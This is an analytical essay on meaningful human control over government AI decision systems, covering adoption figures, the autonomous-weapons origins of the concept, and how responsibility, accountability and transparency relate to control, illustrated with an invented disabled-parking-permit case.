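# Responsibility, accountability and transparency in the human control of government AI

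## AI in government decisions and the call for human control

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, whose tax return to inspect and which visa applicants to interview. Many ethicists and lawyers hold that people must keep meaningful human control over these decisions, meaning enough control to guide what an automated system does and to be rightly responsible for it. They commonly add that such control requires responsibility, accountability and transparency. Testing that claim takes some knowledge of what these systems do in public offices and where the idea of meaningful control came from.

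### What an AI-assisted decision is

An AI-assisted decision is an official decision in which an AI system supplies a score, a recommendation, a draft or the final outcome. A score is a number or a rank. For example, a benefits office might use a model to estimate the chance of an error in each new claim, then investigate the claims with the highest estimates. A recommendation names a course of action, as when software proposes that a visa officer refuse an application. In a drafted decision, the system writes the text, such as a letter refusing a disabled driver's parking permit, with reasons, and an official edits and signs it. A fully automated decision involves no official. For example, a system might read the documents a student has uploaded, find that the family's income is too high and issue the refusal.

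These categories overlap. If an office stops payment on every claim that scores above 80, the score is in effect an automated decision. A draft refusal is also a recommendation to refuse.

### How widely governments use AI

*Adopting and governing AI in government* (OECD, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 36 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies. Of these, 35 use AI in at least one area of government. Thirty-one use it in internal processes and 27 in public services, up from 23 and 22 of the 33 countries measured in 2023. Nearly two thirds use generative AI, which produces text or images on request and includes the large language models behind chatbots. They use it mostly for drafting, search and summarising, but in 15 countries it also produces reports or summaries that inform decisions. These figures are a poor measure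 of how much each government uses AI, since a single chatbot on a ministry's website is enough to count. The data are also already old, as they describe 2023 and 2024, and neither Germany nor the United States took part.

The US government publishes an inventory of its AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the same total but a rise of 105%, because it starts from a lower count for 2024. Some of the growth comes from changes in what agencies list. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began to list research projects. The inventory omits the Defense Department and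 parts of the intelligence community. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known are still pilots or at an earlier stage.

Brookings finds that 17 of the Social Security Administration's AI uses, about half its list, support service delivery and benefits processing, while 170 uses at the Department of Justice and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security support law enforcement.

Agencies must apply extra safeguards to AI uses they class as "high-impact", of which there were 445 in 2025. A use is high-impact if the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. The previous administration's test was wider and included systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Of the uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their high-risk label, and in more than half of those cases the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis. Valerie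 Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that she finds the definition "extremely narrow". An agency that keeps a person at the end of the process can always say that the person's judgment is the principal basis and so avoid the extra safeguards, which means it already matters in practice whether that person has any control.

Language models have spread through government offices faster than any inventory of separate systems could show. Eric Ueland of the White House budget office said, as FedScoop reported, that more than three quarters of large federal agencies gave a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, only 18% of whom thought governments were using AI effectively. In Japan,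 the Digital Agency asked 6,439 officials in August and September 2026 about Gennai, the government's own generative AI service. According to the Japanese news report *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足* (日本時事新聞, 2026), 71.7% of those who use it at least weekly were satisfied, and the agency put the average saving at 1.83 hours a week. The time saved does not show whether decisions were right. When an official asks a chatbot to draft a refusal, the decision is AI-assisted, but an inventory entry reading "chatbot" will not show that.

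Checks on government AI have grown more slowly than its use. In the OECD survey, 14 of 36 countries require a risk assessment before deploying a system, 11 conduct audits after deployment, and 8 have a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints.

### Why public decisions are different

A bank deciding on loans and a welfare office deciding on benefits may use very similar software, but the welfare office acts under legal authority. Its officials can stop a payment only for the purposes and within the limits that a statute sets, and a decision outside those limits is unlawful even if it is sensible. Unlike a borrower, who can try another bank, an applicant refused a benefit has nowhere else to apply. Officials also act on behalf of the public, including the applicants they refuse.

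Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) build on the last point in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They argue that legitimate authority must run through "an unbroken chain of authorisation" that connects a decision to the people it represents, and that a human agent or institution must bear responsibility for the decision. Their reason is that authorising someone to govern is a relationship between humans, and they leave open whether human judgment is superior. This account of public authority is plausible, but it does not specify which human must stand where in the chain. The contrast with private power is also not absolute. Engin and colleagues note that large technology companies now make weighty decisions about access to work and credit, and that their users have a contract instead of the mandate and representation a citizen would have.

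Much of what officials do with their authority depends on discretion, the freedom the law gives them to use their own judgment in a particular case. A rule that fixes the same penalty for every late tax return gives them no discretion. If the rule lets an official waive the penalty for a "reasonable excuse", the official has to judge whether a flooded house or a dying parent qualifies. Legislators allow discretion because they cannot foresee every case. However, two officials may then treat similar cases differently, and a prejudiced official can act on that prejudice.

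When the law leaves no discretion, a person who checks a system's output can only correct the facts and the arithmetic. The people who wrote the rule or turned it into code then have the influence over the outcome. When officials do have discretion, they can end up following a score instead of using their own judgment. An official who refuses every claim marked red still has legal discretion, but the decisions now depend on the threshold for red, which a designer or a manager chose.

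### How the phrase arose

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. In 2011 a British Ministry of Defence doctrine note said that it would be "only a small technical step" from existing drones to one that fires based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. Two years later a minister promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, compared the two statements and called on the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. At a minimum, this would require that the operator and the planners have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects, that a human start the attack by a positive action, and that those who assess the information and carry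 out the attack be accountable for the outcome. The paper said that setting the parameters of a mission in advance was "clearly not sufficient". Article 36 (2015) later wrote that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the group with making human control central to the discussion. The phrase succeeded partly because it was vague. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for a UN meeting, Roff and Moyes (2016) conceded that "meaningful" served mainly to signal that the concept still needed a shared definition. They called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action and accountability, with mechanisms of control before,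 during and after use.

It was also unclear what humans were meant to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so "meaningful human control" could equally refer to control over whole weapon systems or over their critical functions. Diplomats have not settled the matter. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026, opposition from states including the US and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Experts will instead spend two years drafting an instrument whose legal form is undecided. The Red Cross repeated its call for rules that preserve meaningful human control.

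The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, opened the concept of meaningful human control to civil uses. They wanted a theory that engineers could design for and that covered self-driving cars as well as weapons. Broadly, the theory requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that someone who understands the system take responsibility for its results.

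Human control after the event is more useful in a benefits office than in warfare, because a claimant can often have a refusal overturned, whereas nobody can appeal against a missile strike. But an office may process thousands of cases a day, which makes it hard to supply the information and attention for each claim that Article 36 demanded for each attack. UNIDIR's question also applies here, because control could mean control of the software, of the step it performs, or of every single case.

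### Loops, oversight and control

Three common terms describe a person's role in an automated process. When a human is in the loop, the process cannot finish until a person acts, for instance by approving a proposed refusal. When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. When humans are out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene before the decision takes effect.

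These terms describe a person's position but not what the person can do there. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which official documents often fail to separate clearly. In their usage, control is operational and happens before or while a system runs, such as when a programmed limit restricts what it may do or a person stops it. Oversight is part of policy and governance, or happens afterwards, and works mostly by detecting failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid future ones. Under these definitions, an appeal from an automated judgment to a human reviewer is oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control, because a supervisor who notices a fault must also be able to stop the process.

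Roff and Moyes count accountability after the event as an element of meaningful human control, whereas Manheim and Homewood would class it as oversight. The wider sense of control suits government better, since later review can reverse a decision and change how an office behaves. The narrower sense is still a useful reminder that a right of appeal does not stop a wrong decision letter from being sent in the first place.

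An official might have to confirm a hundred flagged claims before the end of the day, seeing only a name and a red mark for each. She is in the loop and can click "reject", but she does not know what produced the mark, has no time to open the file, and may have to justify every rejection to her manager. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why this kind of presence falls short of control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally, or may lack the information or options to influence it at all. Even someone whose action affects the outcome may be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may not understand what the system can and cannot do. Blaming such a person is also a problem, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Holding someone criminally responsible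 who lacked them is unfair and may fail in court.

Engin and colleagues use the term "nominal oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer has neither the capacity nor the authority to contest the output. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to tick a box in a process that was not designed to respect their judgment. They think having a human in the loop can work if it is well designed, but that anyone who relies on it should give a substantive argument that it does.

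### Five levels, and the point in dispute

The official with the hundred claims is also only one of the people who shape the result. Others do so at five levels of a decision, hers included:

- Law and policy: legislators and ministers decide whether a system may take part in a given kind of decision, and on what terms.
- Design and purchase: developers, contractors and purchasing officials choose the data, what the system predicts and where the thresholds lie.
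- Organisation: managers set the staffing, the training, the time for each case and the consequences of departing from the output.
- Individual case: the reviewing official, the person who sees the system's output in a case, confirms, changes or rejects it.
- Review and redress: appeal bodies, courts, ombudsmen and auditors examine decisions afterwards and correct them or press others to do so.

The second level is often partly outside government. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed an origin.

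Suppose the official confirms a red mark that turns out to be wrong, and a family loses its rent money. One view is that the system failed to respond to the reasons that should have decided the case, wherever in the chain the fault occurred. Another is that the official was never free to decide, and that good design upstream cannot make up for this. A third is that the institution should answer for choosing the system and setting her quota. These views differ on what makes human control real and who must hold it.

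## What responsibility, accountability and transparency mean

People who disagree about who should control government AI often use the same words in different senses. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations; its author counted 113 distinct conceptions of accountability. They also note that the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Michael Davis each list nine senses of "responsibility", and that the lists differ.

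An invented case illustrates the differences. A woman with multiple sclerosis applies to her city council for a disabled parking permit. Under the rules, she is entitled to one because she cannot walk fifty metres on most days. The council's AI system reads her medical file, gives most weight to a hospital letter that describes one good day, and recommends refusal. The reviewing official confirms the recommendation, and the council wrongly refuses the permit.

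### Responsibility

Some responsibilities concern what is still to come and others what has already happened. Van de Poel has a formula for each, and Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2020), in *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, set out both. A and B stand for people or bodies, and X for a task, an action, an outcome or an area of authority:

- A has forward-looking responsibility to B for X if A owes it to B to see to it that X.
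- A has backward-looking responsibility to B for X if it is fitting for B to hold A responsible for X.

The reviewing official owes it to the applicant to see to it that the decision rests on the whole medical file. She may also owe it to her manager to finish sixty files a day. Because the formula includes B, the person to whom the duty is owed, it shows that her duties to different people can conflict. A job description that makes her "responsible for permits" hides this conflict because it leaves out whom she is responsible to.

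The backward-looking formula looks circular because "responsible" appears on both sides, but it gets its content from what B may do in holding A responsible. According to van de Poel, B may require A to explain (accountability), blame A (blameworthiness) or make A bear the cost (liability). He adds two varieties that are mainly forward-looking: the obligation to see to something, as in the first formula, and responsibility as a virtue, the quality of a person who takes her duties seriously. An official with that quality might ring the hospital about an odd letter even though no rule requires it. *Varieties of responsibility* (2018) examines the same five varieties and argues that the functions of attributing them do not necessarily contradict each other. For example, the council could pay the applicant's taxi fares because it is liable, without blaming anyone.

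Blame needs more than a bad outcome. Verdiesen and colleagues take three conditions from van de Poel:

- Capacity: the agent is able to act responsibly. On the usual assumption, the official meets this condition and the software does not.
- Causality: an act or omission of the agent's contributed to the outcome. The official confirmed the refusal, and a designer chose how the system weighs letters, so both meet it.
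- Wrongdoing: there is a reasonable suspicion that the agent did something wrong or could have prevented it.

The wrongdoing condition requires only a reasonable suspicion of wrongdoing, after which the official must show that she is not to blame. The three conditions together therefore justify asking her for an explanation, and whether she deserves blame depends on her reply. Verdiesen and colleagues say that a person is blameworthy only for a wrong that she can neither justify nor excuse. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) follows the same order, in which the person in charge first owes an answer and can be blamed only if that answer fails. If the official can show that her screen displayed only the one letter, she has a good excuse, and suspicion moves to whoever designed the screen. When everyone has a good excuse, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody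 can fairly be held responsible.

A person can have backward-looking responsibility for an outcome without failing in a forward-looking responsibility. A technician who carelessly deletes half the applicant's file can be to blame for the refusal of her permit, even though it was never his job to make sure she got it.

### Accountability

The most practical definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). Mark Bovens wanted a way to tell whether European Union officials were accountable. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

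The actor can be a single official or a whole organisation. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies much the same definition to AI systems and concludes that too often people cannot question them, discuss the answers or impose a sanction. A language model can now produce an explanation of a draft refusal when asked, but it is hard to see what sanction the council could impose on it, so the account has to come from the people and bodies that use the system.

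The forum must be a specific person or body, such as a superior, a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist, so a press release addressed to everyone does not count. The forum does not need to have given the actor its powers. For example, a court can call a council to account without having appointed it.

Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. "The system recommended refusal" explains what the official did, but it does not justify refusing a woman who met the legal test. The duty to give an account may be formal, as when a statute requires an annual report, or informal, as with a press conference. The account covers conduct, which is harder to delimit when an AI agent works on a case over several days, requesting records, following up with the hospital and drafting the letter. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) points out that accountability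 for such systems has to cover extended courses of action, because there is no single moment of decision to examine.

The forum can test the account by asking questions. A tribunal might ask which documents the system read and how long the official had the file open. The forum can then judge the conduct, favourably or not.

Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. Without that possibility, he argues, the actor is merely providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who investigate citizens' complaints, often cannot impose sanctions but still obtain redress. Pressure may also come from another body, as when an ombudsman publishes a finding and parliament then presses the minister. Consequences do not have to be punishments. Cranefield and Oren report a list of four remedies. In the permit case, these would be issuing the permit, disciplining whoever was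 at fault, compensating the applicant, and changing the system so that the error does not recur.

Bovens sorts accountability into five kinds by the forum that demands it. The table applies each to the invented permit system.

| Kind | Typical forum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Elected representatives, voters, parties, the media | The transport minister answers in parliament for a sharp rise in refusals since councils adopted the system |
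| Legal | Courts | The council defends the refusal before an administrative court, which compares it with the statute |
| Administrative | Auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen | The audit office examines the system's error rate and what it cost |
| Professional | Professional associations, disciplinary tribunals | A doctor on the council's staff explains to a medical tribunal why she approved the system's summaries unread |
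| Social | Interest groups, clients, the wider public | The council reports its refusal rates to a panel of disabled residents and takes their questions |

Bovens doubts that social accountability always counts as accountability, because such panels often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. He also describes the "problem of many eyes", which arises because forums apply different criteria. A court could find the refusal unlawful while the audit office praises the system for saving money.

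Forums have the reverse difficulty, the "problem of many hands", when so many people contributed to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. Bovens describes four ways around it. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a body, hold the person at the top responsible, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each official by what he or she did. He considers the individual approach the most morally adequate because it makes blame proportionate to contribution. But it requires the most information, and with an AI system the forum may have to reconstruct a contractor's choices as well as those of officials.

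Accountability happens after the fact, although an official who expects a tribunal to question her may read the next file more carefully. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Orders, budgets and laws also direct what officials do, without anyone having to explain their conduct to a forum.

In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) calls this relationship accountability as a mechanism and distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue. People praise an official or an office for the virtue, which is roughly a willingness to act openly, fairly and responsively. They disagree about its standards. Some hold that a good civil servant obeys the government of the day, others that she responds to widely felt public needs. Politicians also use the word for show. Between 2001 and 2006, members of the US Congress proposed 50 to 70 bills with "accountability"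 in the title in each two-year term, and most of the bills rarely used the word again.

A permit office that publishes its mistakes, consults disabled residents and apologises readily has the virtue of accountability, but it lacks the mechanism if no tribunal can hear appeals against it. Another office might have the mechanism, because it must defend its refusals in court, and still be secretive and rude. Bovens thinks democratic government needs both, because the virtue gives officials legitimacy and the mechanism helps keep them virtuous. He also reports a worry that officials under too frequent scrutiny may get better at satisfying the forums they answer to without serving the public any better. When a minister promises "accountable AI", the promise could mean either the virtue or the mechanism, so it helps to find out which.

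### Transparency

Transparency is the availability, to a given audience, of usable information about a system, a decision and the people behind them. Much of what offices disclose does not meet this definition because the audience cannot use it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) adopts the transparency scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where information is merely disclosed, and effective transparency, where the audience can understand and use it. If the council posted ten thousand pages of technical files, the applicant would probably understand no more than before.

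*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a paper on public registers of algorithms, argues that anyone who promises transparency has to decide what to show, to whom, how and for what purpose.

The council could show how the model works in general, including its training data, code and error rate. It could explain the single decision. Or it could disclose the choices people made in buying and using the system. On the technical side, the Council of Europe's 2024 explanatory report on its AI convention defines interpretability as the ability to understand how a system makes its predictions or decisions, and explainability as the capacity to explain in understandable terms why it produced an output. The report acknowledges that even the people who design or deploy a system often cannot trace exactly how it reached a particular outcome.

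Openness about the model would not help the applicant much. She might learn that the system is right in 94% of cases, but not whether it was right in hers. An explanation of the decision in her case would identify the hospital letter that counted against her, and she could then send a better one. It should also tell her that software read her file, since the Council of Europe's report counts informing people about the type and level of automation as part of transparency.

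The refusal may result from an earlier decision by the council. Suppose the council bought the system to cut the number of permits by a fifth and had the threshold set accordingly. Nobody could discover that purpose by inspecting the model. Murray-Rust and colleagues criticise most work on explaining AI as too narrow because it covers how models work internally and leaves out the organisation around them. They cite earlier research on how hard it can be to find out an algorithm's public purpose, the contract terms on data, and the plans for checking whether the algorithm works.

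Heald also sorts transparency by direction. It is upwards when superiors can observe their subordinates, and downwards when the people subject to decisions can see what the decision-makers do. The manager in the permit office may know how many seconds the official spends on each file, while the applicant does not know there is a time limit.

Auditors and the public differ in what they may see and what they can do with it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) argues that disclosure to either can serve public accountability, one directly and the other indirectly. It defines an auditor as someone with a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, though the power to punish a false answer may belong to a court. Auditors can also examine material that a council could not publish. *Discrimination, artificial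 intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that full publication may leak personal data or let people game a system. It suggests that public bodies give researchers and civil society groups controlled access in secure environments, much as statistical agencies do with sensitive records. However, an applicant then has to rely on an auditor she did not choose, who may check average accuracy and never open her file.

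According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require public disclosure of government AI systems, the lowest result of any indicator in the index. In Canada, federal departments must assess the automated systems they use in decisions about individuals and publish information about those systems. Colombia adopted a directive in 2025 that sets the minimum information that must be published about a system, including its purpose and data.

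Loi and Spielkamp distinguish four purposes of public transparency. It may deter misconduct, since officials behave better when others can see them. It may improve the technology by drawing criticism from experts and citizens. It may help people decide whether to use a system, although an applicant for a permit has no such choice. These three purposes depend on disclosure having the intended effect. The fourth purpose is to make public debate possible, which they link to democratic self-government. On that view, citizens are entitled to the information even if few read it and nothing improves. They acknowledge that some will find this unpersuasive if the public lacks the interest or skill to take part.

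### One refusal, three versions

The permit case can have each value without the other two. In one version, it has transparency but neither accountability nor responsibility. The council has published the system's code, its test results and the contract, and the refusal letter identifies the hospital letter that decided the matter. Anyone can see the mistake, but the law gives the applicant no appeal, and no court, auditor or councillor has the power to question the office. Nobody had the job of checking how the system weighs letters, and everyone who handled the file acted sensibly on the information they had.

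Now suppose the official had the whole file, enough time and a clear duty to read it, but confirmed the refusal without doing so because she wanted to go home. She is responsible for the refusal and deserves blame. But the refusal letter is one sentence long, the office keeps no record of how officials handle files, and no outside body hears complaints, so nobody will ever ask her about it.

A case of accountability alone is harder to construct. The contractor updates the system after careful tests, but the update contains a fault that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. No one at the council has the duty to check updates. An ombudsman questions the chief executive in private, finds the refusal wrong and persuades the council to issue the permit. The council has answered for its conduct and faced a consequence, although no individual is to blame. Neither the applicant nor the public learns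 what happened. The ombudsman does, because a forum needs information to ask questions. Accountability can therefore exist without transparency to the public, but it always needs some transparency to the forum.

### Where the definitions conflict

Definitions differ on whether the ombudsman's inquiry is a complete case of accountability. It meets every part of Bovens's definition. Loi and Spielkamp, however, make responsibility one element of accountability, alongside sanctionability and answerability, which is the duty to reveal one's reasons to someone entitled to ask for them. In their account, responsibility is the ground for praise, blame and legal sanctions, so an inquiry that cannot identify a responsible person leaves accountability incomplete. Verdiesen and colleagues instead treat accountability as a form of backward-looking responsibility, the obligation to explain one's action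 to a forum. By their definition, the chief executive bears responsibility simply because she has to answer, even though she did nothing wrong.

Other writers distinguish these terms differently. Cranefield and Oren describe a view on which responsibility concerns a person's own conscience and professional ethics, while accountability concerns outside scrutiny. In moral philosophy, the "accountability" view of responsibility is about when resentment is appropriate, which is close to what van de Poel calls blameworthiness, and the "answerability" view is about demands for justification. The political scientist Jonathan Fox treats transparency and accountability as overlapping. In his view, an institution that must produce answers is already accountable in a soft sense, and becomes fully accountable when someone can also sanction it or make it compensate people. Bovens separates the two because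 an office can disclose information without any particular forum examining it. He also notes that French, German and Dutch have no exact equivalent of "accountability", which adds to the confusion.

Bovens's narrow definition is practical for examining a government office because one can find out whether a forum exists, what it may ask and what consequences it can bring about without first settling who was at fault. But an office can pass this test while the person who caused the harm goes unnoticed, so responsibility needs a separate check.

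Legal texts do not always separate responsibility from accountability. The Council of Europe's convention combines them in a single principle of "accountability and responsibility". Its explanatory report lists measures that may serve this principle, including liability rules, procedures for contesting decisions, "or the placement of specific responsibilities and obligations on operators". A government could let people appeal refused permits, cite this as compliance, and still not specify whose duty it was to make sure the system read the whole file.

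## Are all three values needed for human control?

An office can have responsibility, accountability or transparency without the other two. People may still need all three to control an AI system, because each might contribute something different. Many writers think all three are needed, though they do not all mean the same thing by that claim.

### The argument that control needs all three

Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, make the most direct argument. They start from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which supplies the first step:

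1. People have meaningful control over a system only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter, and if investigators can trace its actions to someone who knows and accepts their responsibility.
2. A system will respond to those reasons only if particular people have a duty, from the start, to build and run it so that it does. Control therefore needs responsibility.
3. People will keep to such duties only if somebody can later make them explain themselves, under threat of consequences. Control therefore needs accountability.
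4. Users cannot judge when to overrule a system, and investigators cannot find out who acted, without information about the system and the decisions around it. Control therefore needs transparency.

Some officials read every page of a file even though nobody will ever ask them about it, so it is too strong to say that people keep to their duties only under threat. But an office without accountability has to rely on having such officials.

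Methnani and colleagues give transparency four roles. It helps users adjust their trust. For example, an official who knows the system often misreads handwritten letters can check those files and spend less time on the rest. It makes verification possible, because a record of each decision lets an investigator work out who was responsible, provided the record covers human choices as well as the software's output. It helps people find unfairness in the data and the design. It also supports contestability, an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. They are cautious about this last role because explaining how a system reached a refusal does not show that the refusal was correct and permissible, since that also depends on the rules and on what other people did.

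Their practical proposal is variable autonomy, an idea from robotics. A system with variable autonomy can shift, while running, anywhere between acting alone and leaving everything to a human operator. Its designers must decide which of its powers can change, who may change them and what triggers a change. In some designs only a human can start a transfer of control, while in others the system can also hand a task back. A permit office might let its system approve clear cases alone but send every proposed refusal to an official, and a manager could suspend the automatic approvals if errors began to appear.

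Methnani and colleagues think this arrangement provides all three values. Designers must specify who does what before anyone can hand over control, and the person who takes over needs enough information to act. Their example is the Apple Card, a credit card for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Customers complained that the system gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives. When they appealed, they were told that an algorithm had decided and that they could not challenge its output. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Methnani and colleagues argue that, with variable autonomy, an identifiable member of staff would have had the information to explain each decision and the power to step in.

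The paper does not test the proposal. It accepts that the person who has to take over may be overloaded, out of practice or slow to respond. Another problem is that the software will not trigger a handover if it misreads a hospital letter but registers no doubt. The paper also holds that clear roles fulfil accountability because an account "can be presented as needed". This falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because no forum has to ask for the account.

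### Why public bodies have a special reason

Loi and Spielkamp start with an ideal case of delegation. An official who hands a task to software keeps full responsibility for what it does if she controls her own actions directly, has a reasonable guarantee that the software merely carries out her will, and fully understands how relying on it affects her beliefs and values. Real delegation usually departs from this ideal in one or more of three ways.

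- Distributed responsibility: several people shape the outcome. In their example, a personnel officer ranks job applicants with rating software because her managers encourage it, gave her little training and leave her no time for anything else. If the ranking is unfair, she is not the only one responsible.
- Induced acceptance: the user relies on a system that serves someone else's goals, because avoiding it would cost too much. A contractor might tune a permit system to close files quickly when the official who has to use it wants to get them right.
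- Acceptance through ignorance: the user does not understand what the system can do or how it reaches its results. The personnel officer does not know that the software is unreliable for the post she is filling.

Loi and Spielkamp argue that all three weaken accountability, whether the software is a neural network or a simple list of rules. Distributed responsibility creates the problem of many hands. A user who accepts a system through ignorance can give an honest but unsatisfactory reason. For example, the personnel officer may sincerely but wrongly say that the rating was the fairest method available to her. The rejected applicant may also have a right to question the personnel department but not the managers or the developer.

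Loi and Spielkamp then describe a case in which a company's chief executive has sounder ethical and economic principles than anyone in government. She builds them into software that the government buys without understanding it, and the public ends up better off than if the software had followed the government's own specifications. Loi and Spielkamp still object, because a developer who does not answer to the public is now shaping public decisions, which they call a benign form of technocracy. As with public disclosure, they hold that self-government entitles citizens to answers whether or not the answers improve anything.

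This is a good argument for accountability in government, but it mostly shows that accountability depends on control, because officials who lack control cannot properly account for what they do. It does not prove that control depends on accountability. Loi and Spielkamp also note that distributed responsibility does not always destroy control. If three officials decide permits together as equals and all understand the system, they may control it well, even though an outsider would struggle to know which of them to hold to account.

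### Taking each value away

One way to test whether control needs a value is to remove it and keep the other two as far as possible.

*Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, describes a near miss that shows how responsibility contributes to human control. A social worker used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment, and got a summary with a completely different meaning from the original. She found the error because she read the summary. A participant said the client might otherwise not have received the right care plan. If her employer had made nobody responsible for checking summaries, a careful social worker would still have caught the error but a hurried one might not have, so control would have depended on who was on duty.

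An office can do without blame more easily than without the duty to check. If it promised not to punish honest mistakes, its staff would have as much control over the system as before, and perhaps more, because they might report more faults. The difference between duty and blame also explains how control can require responsibility, even though people generally need control over an outcome before anyone can fairly blame them for it. The duty to check comes before the decision and helps to produce control, whereas blame comes afterwards.

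Without accountability, the official has the whole file, a clear duty to read it and the authority to reject the recommendation, but no court, auditor or manager will ever question her. She still controls today's decision. But if she starts to skip files next month, nobody can make her stop, and an applicant she wrongly refuses cannot get the refusal changed. The applicant and the public therefore lose control immediately, while the official keeps hers for as long as she is conscientious. Murray-Rust and colleagues similarly consider disclosure meaningful only when it reaches the people subject to decisions and can bring about change.

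The effect of removing transparency depends on who loses the information. If the official cannot see what the system relied on or when it tends to fail, she can reject any of its outputs but has no basis for choosing which, like the official with the hundred flagged claims. If auditors and courts lose the information, they cannot test her account. If only the public loses it, officials and auditors may still have all they need. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes such an arrangement for public grants. It uses remote attestation, which lets a computer prove to an outsider which software it ran, to create a record that auditors can check while the model stays secret. According to the paper, this cannot ensure good human oversight, which depends on the reviewers' competence and their institution's incentives.

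Which values are needed depends on who is meant to be in control. An official needs a duty and usable information to control a decision. She could manage for a while without a forum to answer to, and indefinitely without public disclosure. If citizens are meant to control the office, they need a forum that answers to them, and that forum needs information.

### Different purposes, different arrangements

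People who call for human control often don't say why they want it. An office might want it for at least five purposes, which require different arrangements.

| Purpose | Where a person is needed | What someone has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and safety | Wherever tests show that a person reduces errors | When not to trust the system |
| Having someone to hold responsible | At any stage, if the assignment is clear | Enough for that person to form a justified belief about the output |
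| Dignity | At the end, making the final decision | Enough to decide for herself |
| Democratic engagement or consent | Among the people affected | Enough to question the system and challenge its results |
| Trust in the institution | Wherever people can see one | Possibly very little |

If the permit office cares only about accuracy, and tests show that its officials overturn more correct recommendations than wrong ones, it should stop asking them to review cases. If it wants someone to be responsible, it can name the head of the service, who may never open a file. Software that explains a refusal by showing which letter led to it may be enough for a forum that wants to know the reason, but it cannot make anyone responsible.

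The variety of purposes is a good reason to reject any fixed package of safeguards, but a weaker reason to drop one of the three values altogether, since a benefits office usually has several of these purposes at once. Maintaining trust is also a suspect purpose by itself, because an office that keeps a powerless reviewer to reassure applicants has only the appearance of control.

### The defence of automated government

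Some legal scholars argue that well-tested software could make many official decisions without a person involved in each case. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, conclude that US agencies could use machine learning in this way without breaching established legal principles. They think an official who uses an algorithm does not give it her authority, just as a food official does not give hers to the thermometer she uses to find the best temperature for storing fish. Officials specify the algorithm's goal, and they can reject its output, change it or "pull the plug".

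The thermometer comparison is imperfect because the designers of many machine-learning systems, unlike thermometer makers, have to decide which errors are worse, such as wrongly refusing a permit or wrongly granting one. They can set how heavily one kind of error counts against the other. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge this and ask who should have the power to turn a moral judgment into a ratio between the two errors. They also advise agencies not to leave these settings to junior analysts, who may not realise how much depends on them.

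On individual decisions, Coglianese and Lehr rely on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case in which the US Supreme Court let officials stop disability benefits without a prior hearing. Courts applying it weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. In *Mathews*, reviewers had reversed 3.3% of decisions on appeal, and a later court accepted 4.4%. Courts have treated error rates of about 50% as a substantial risk. The cases in between are inconsistent. One opinion described an error rate of 18.96% as slight, and another called 11.67% high. Coglianese and Lehr infer that an algorithm with an error rate below 5% would probably be acceptable.

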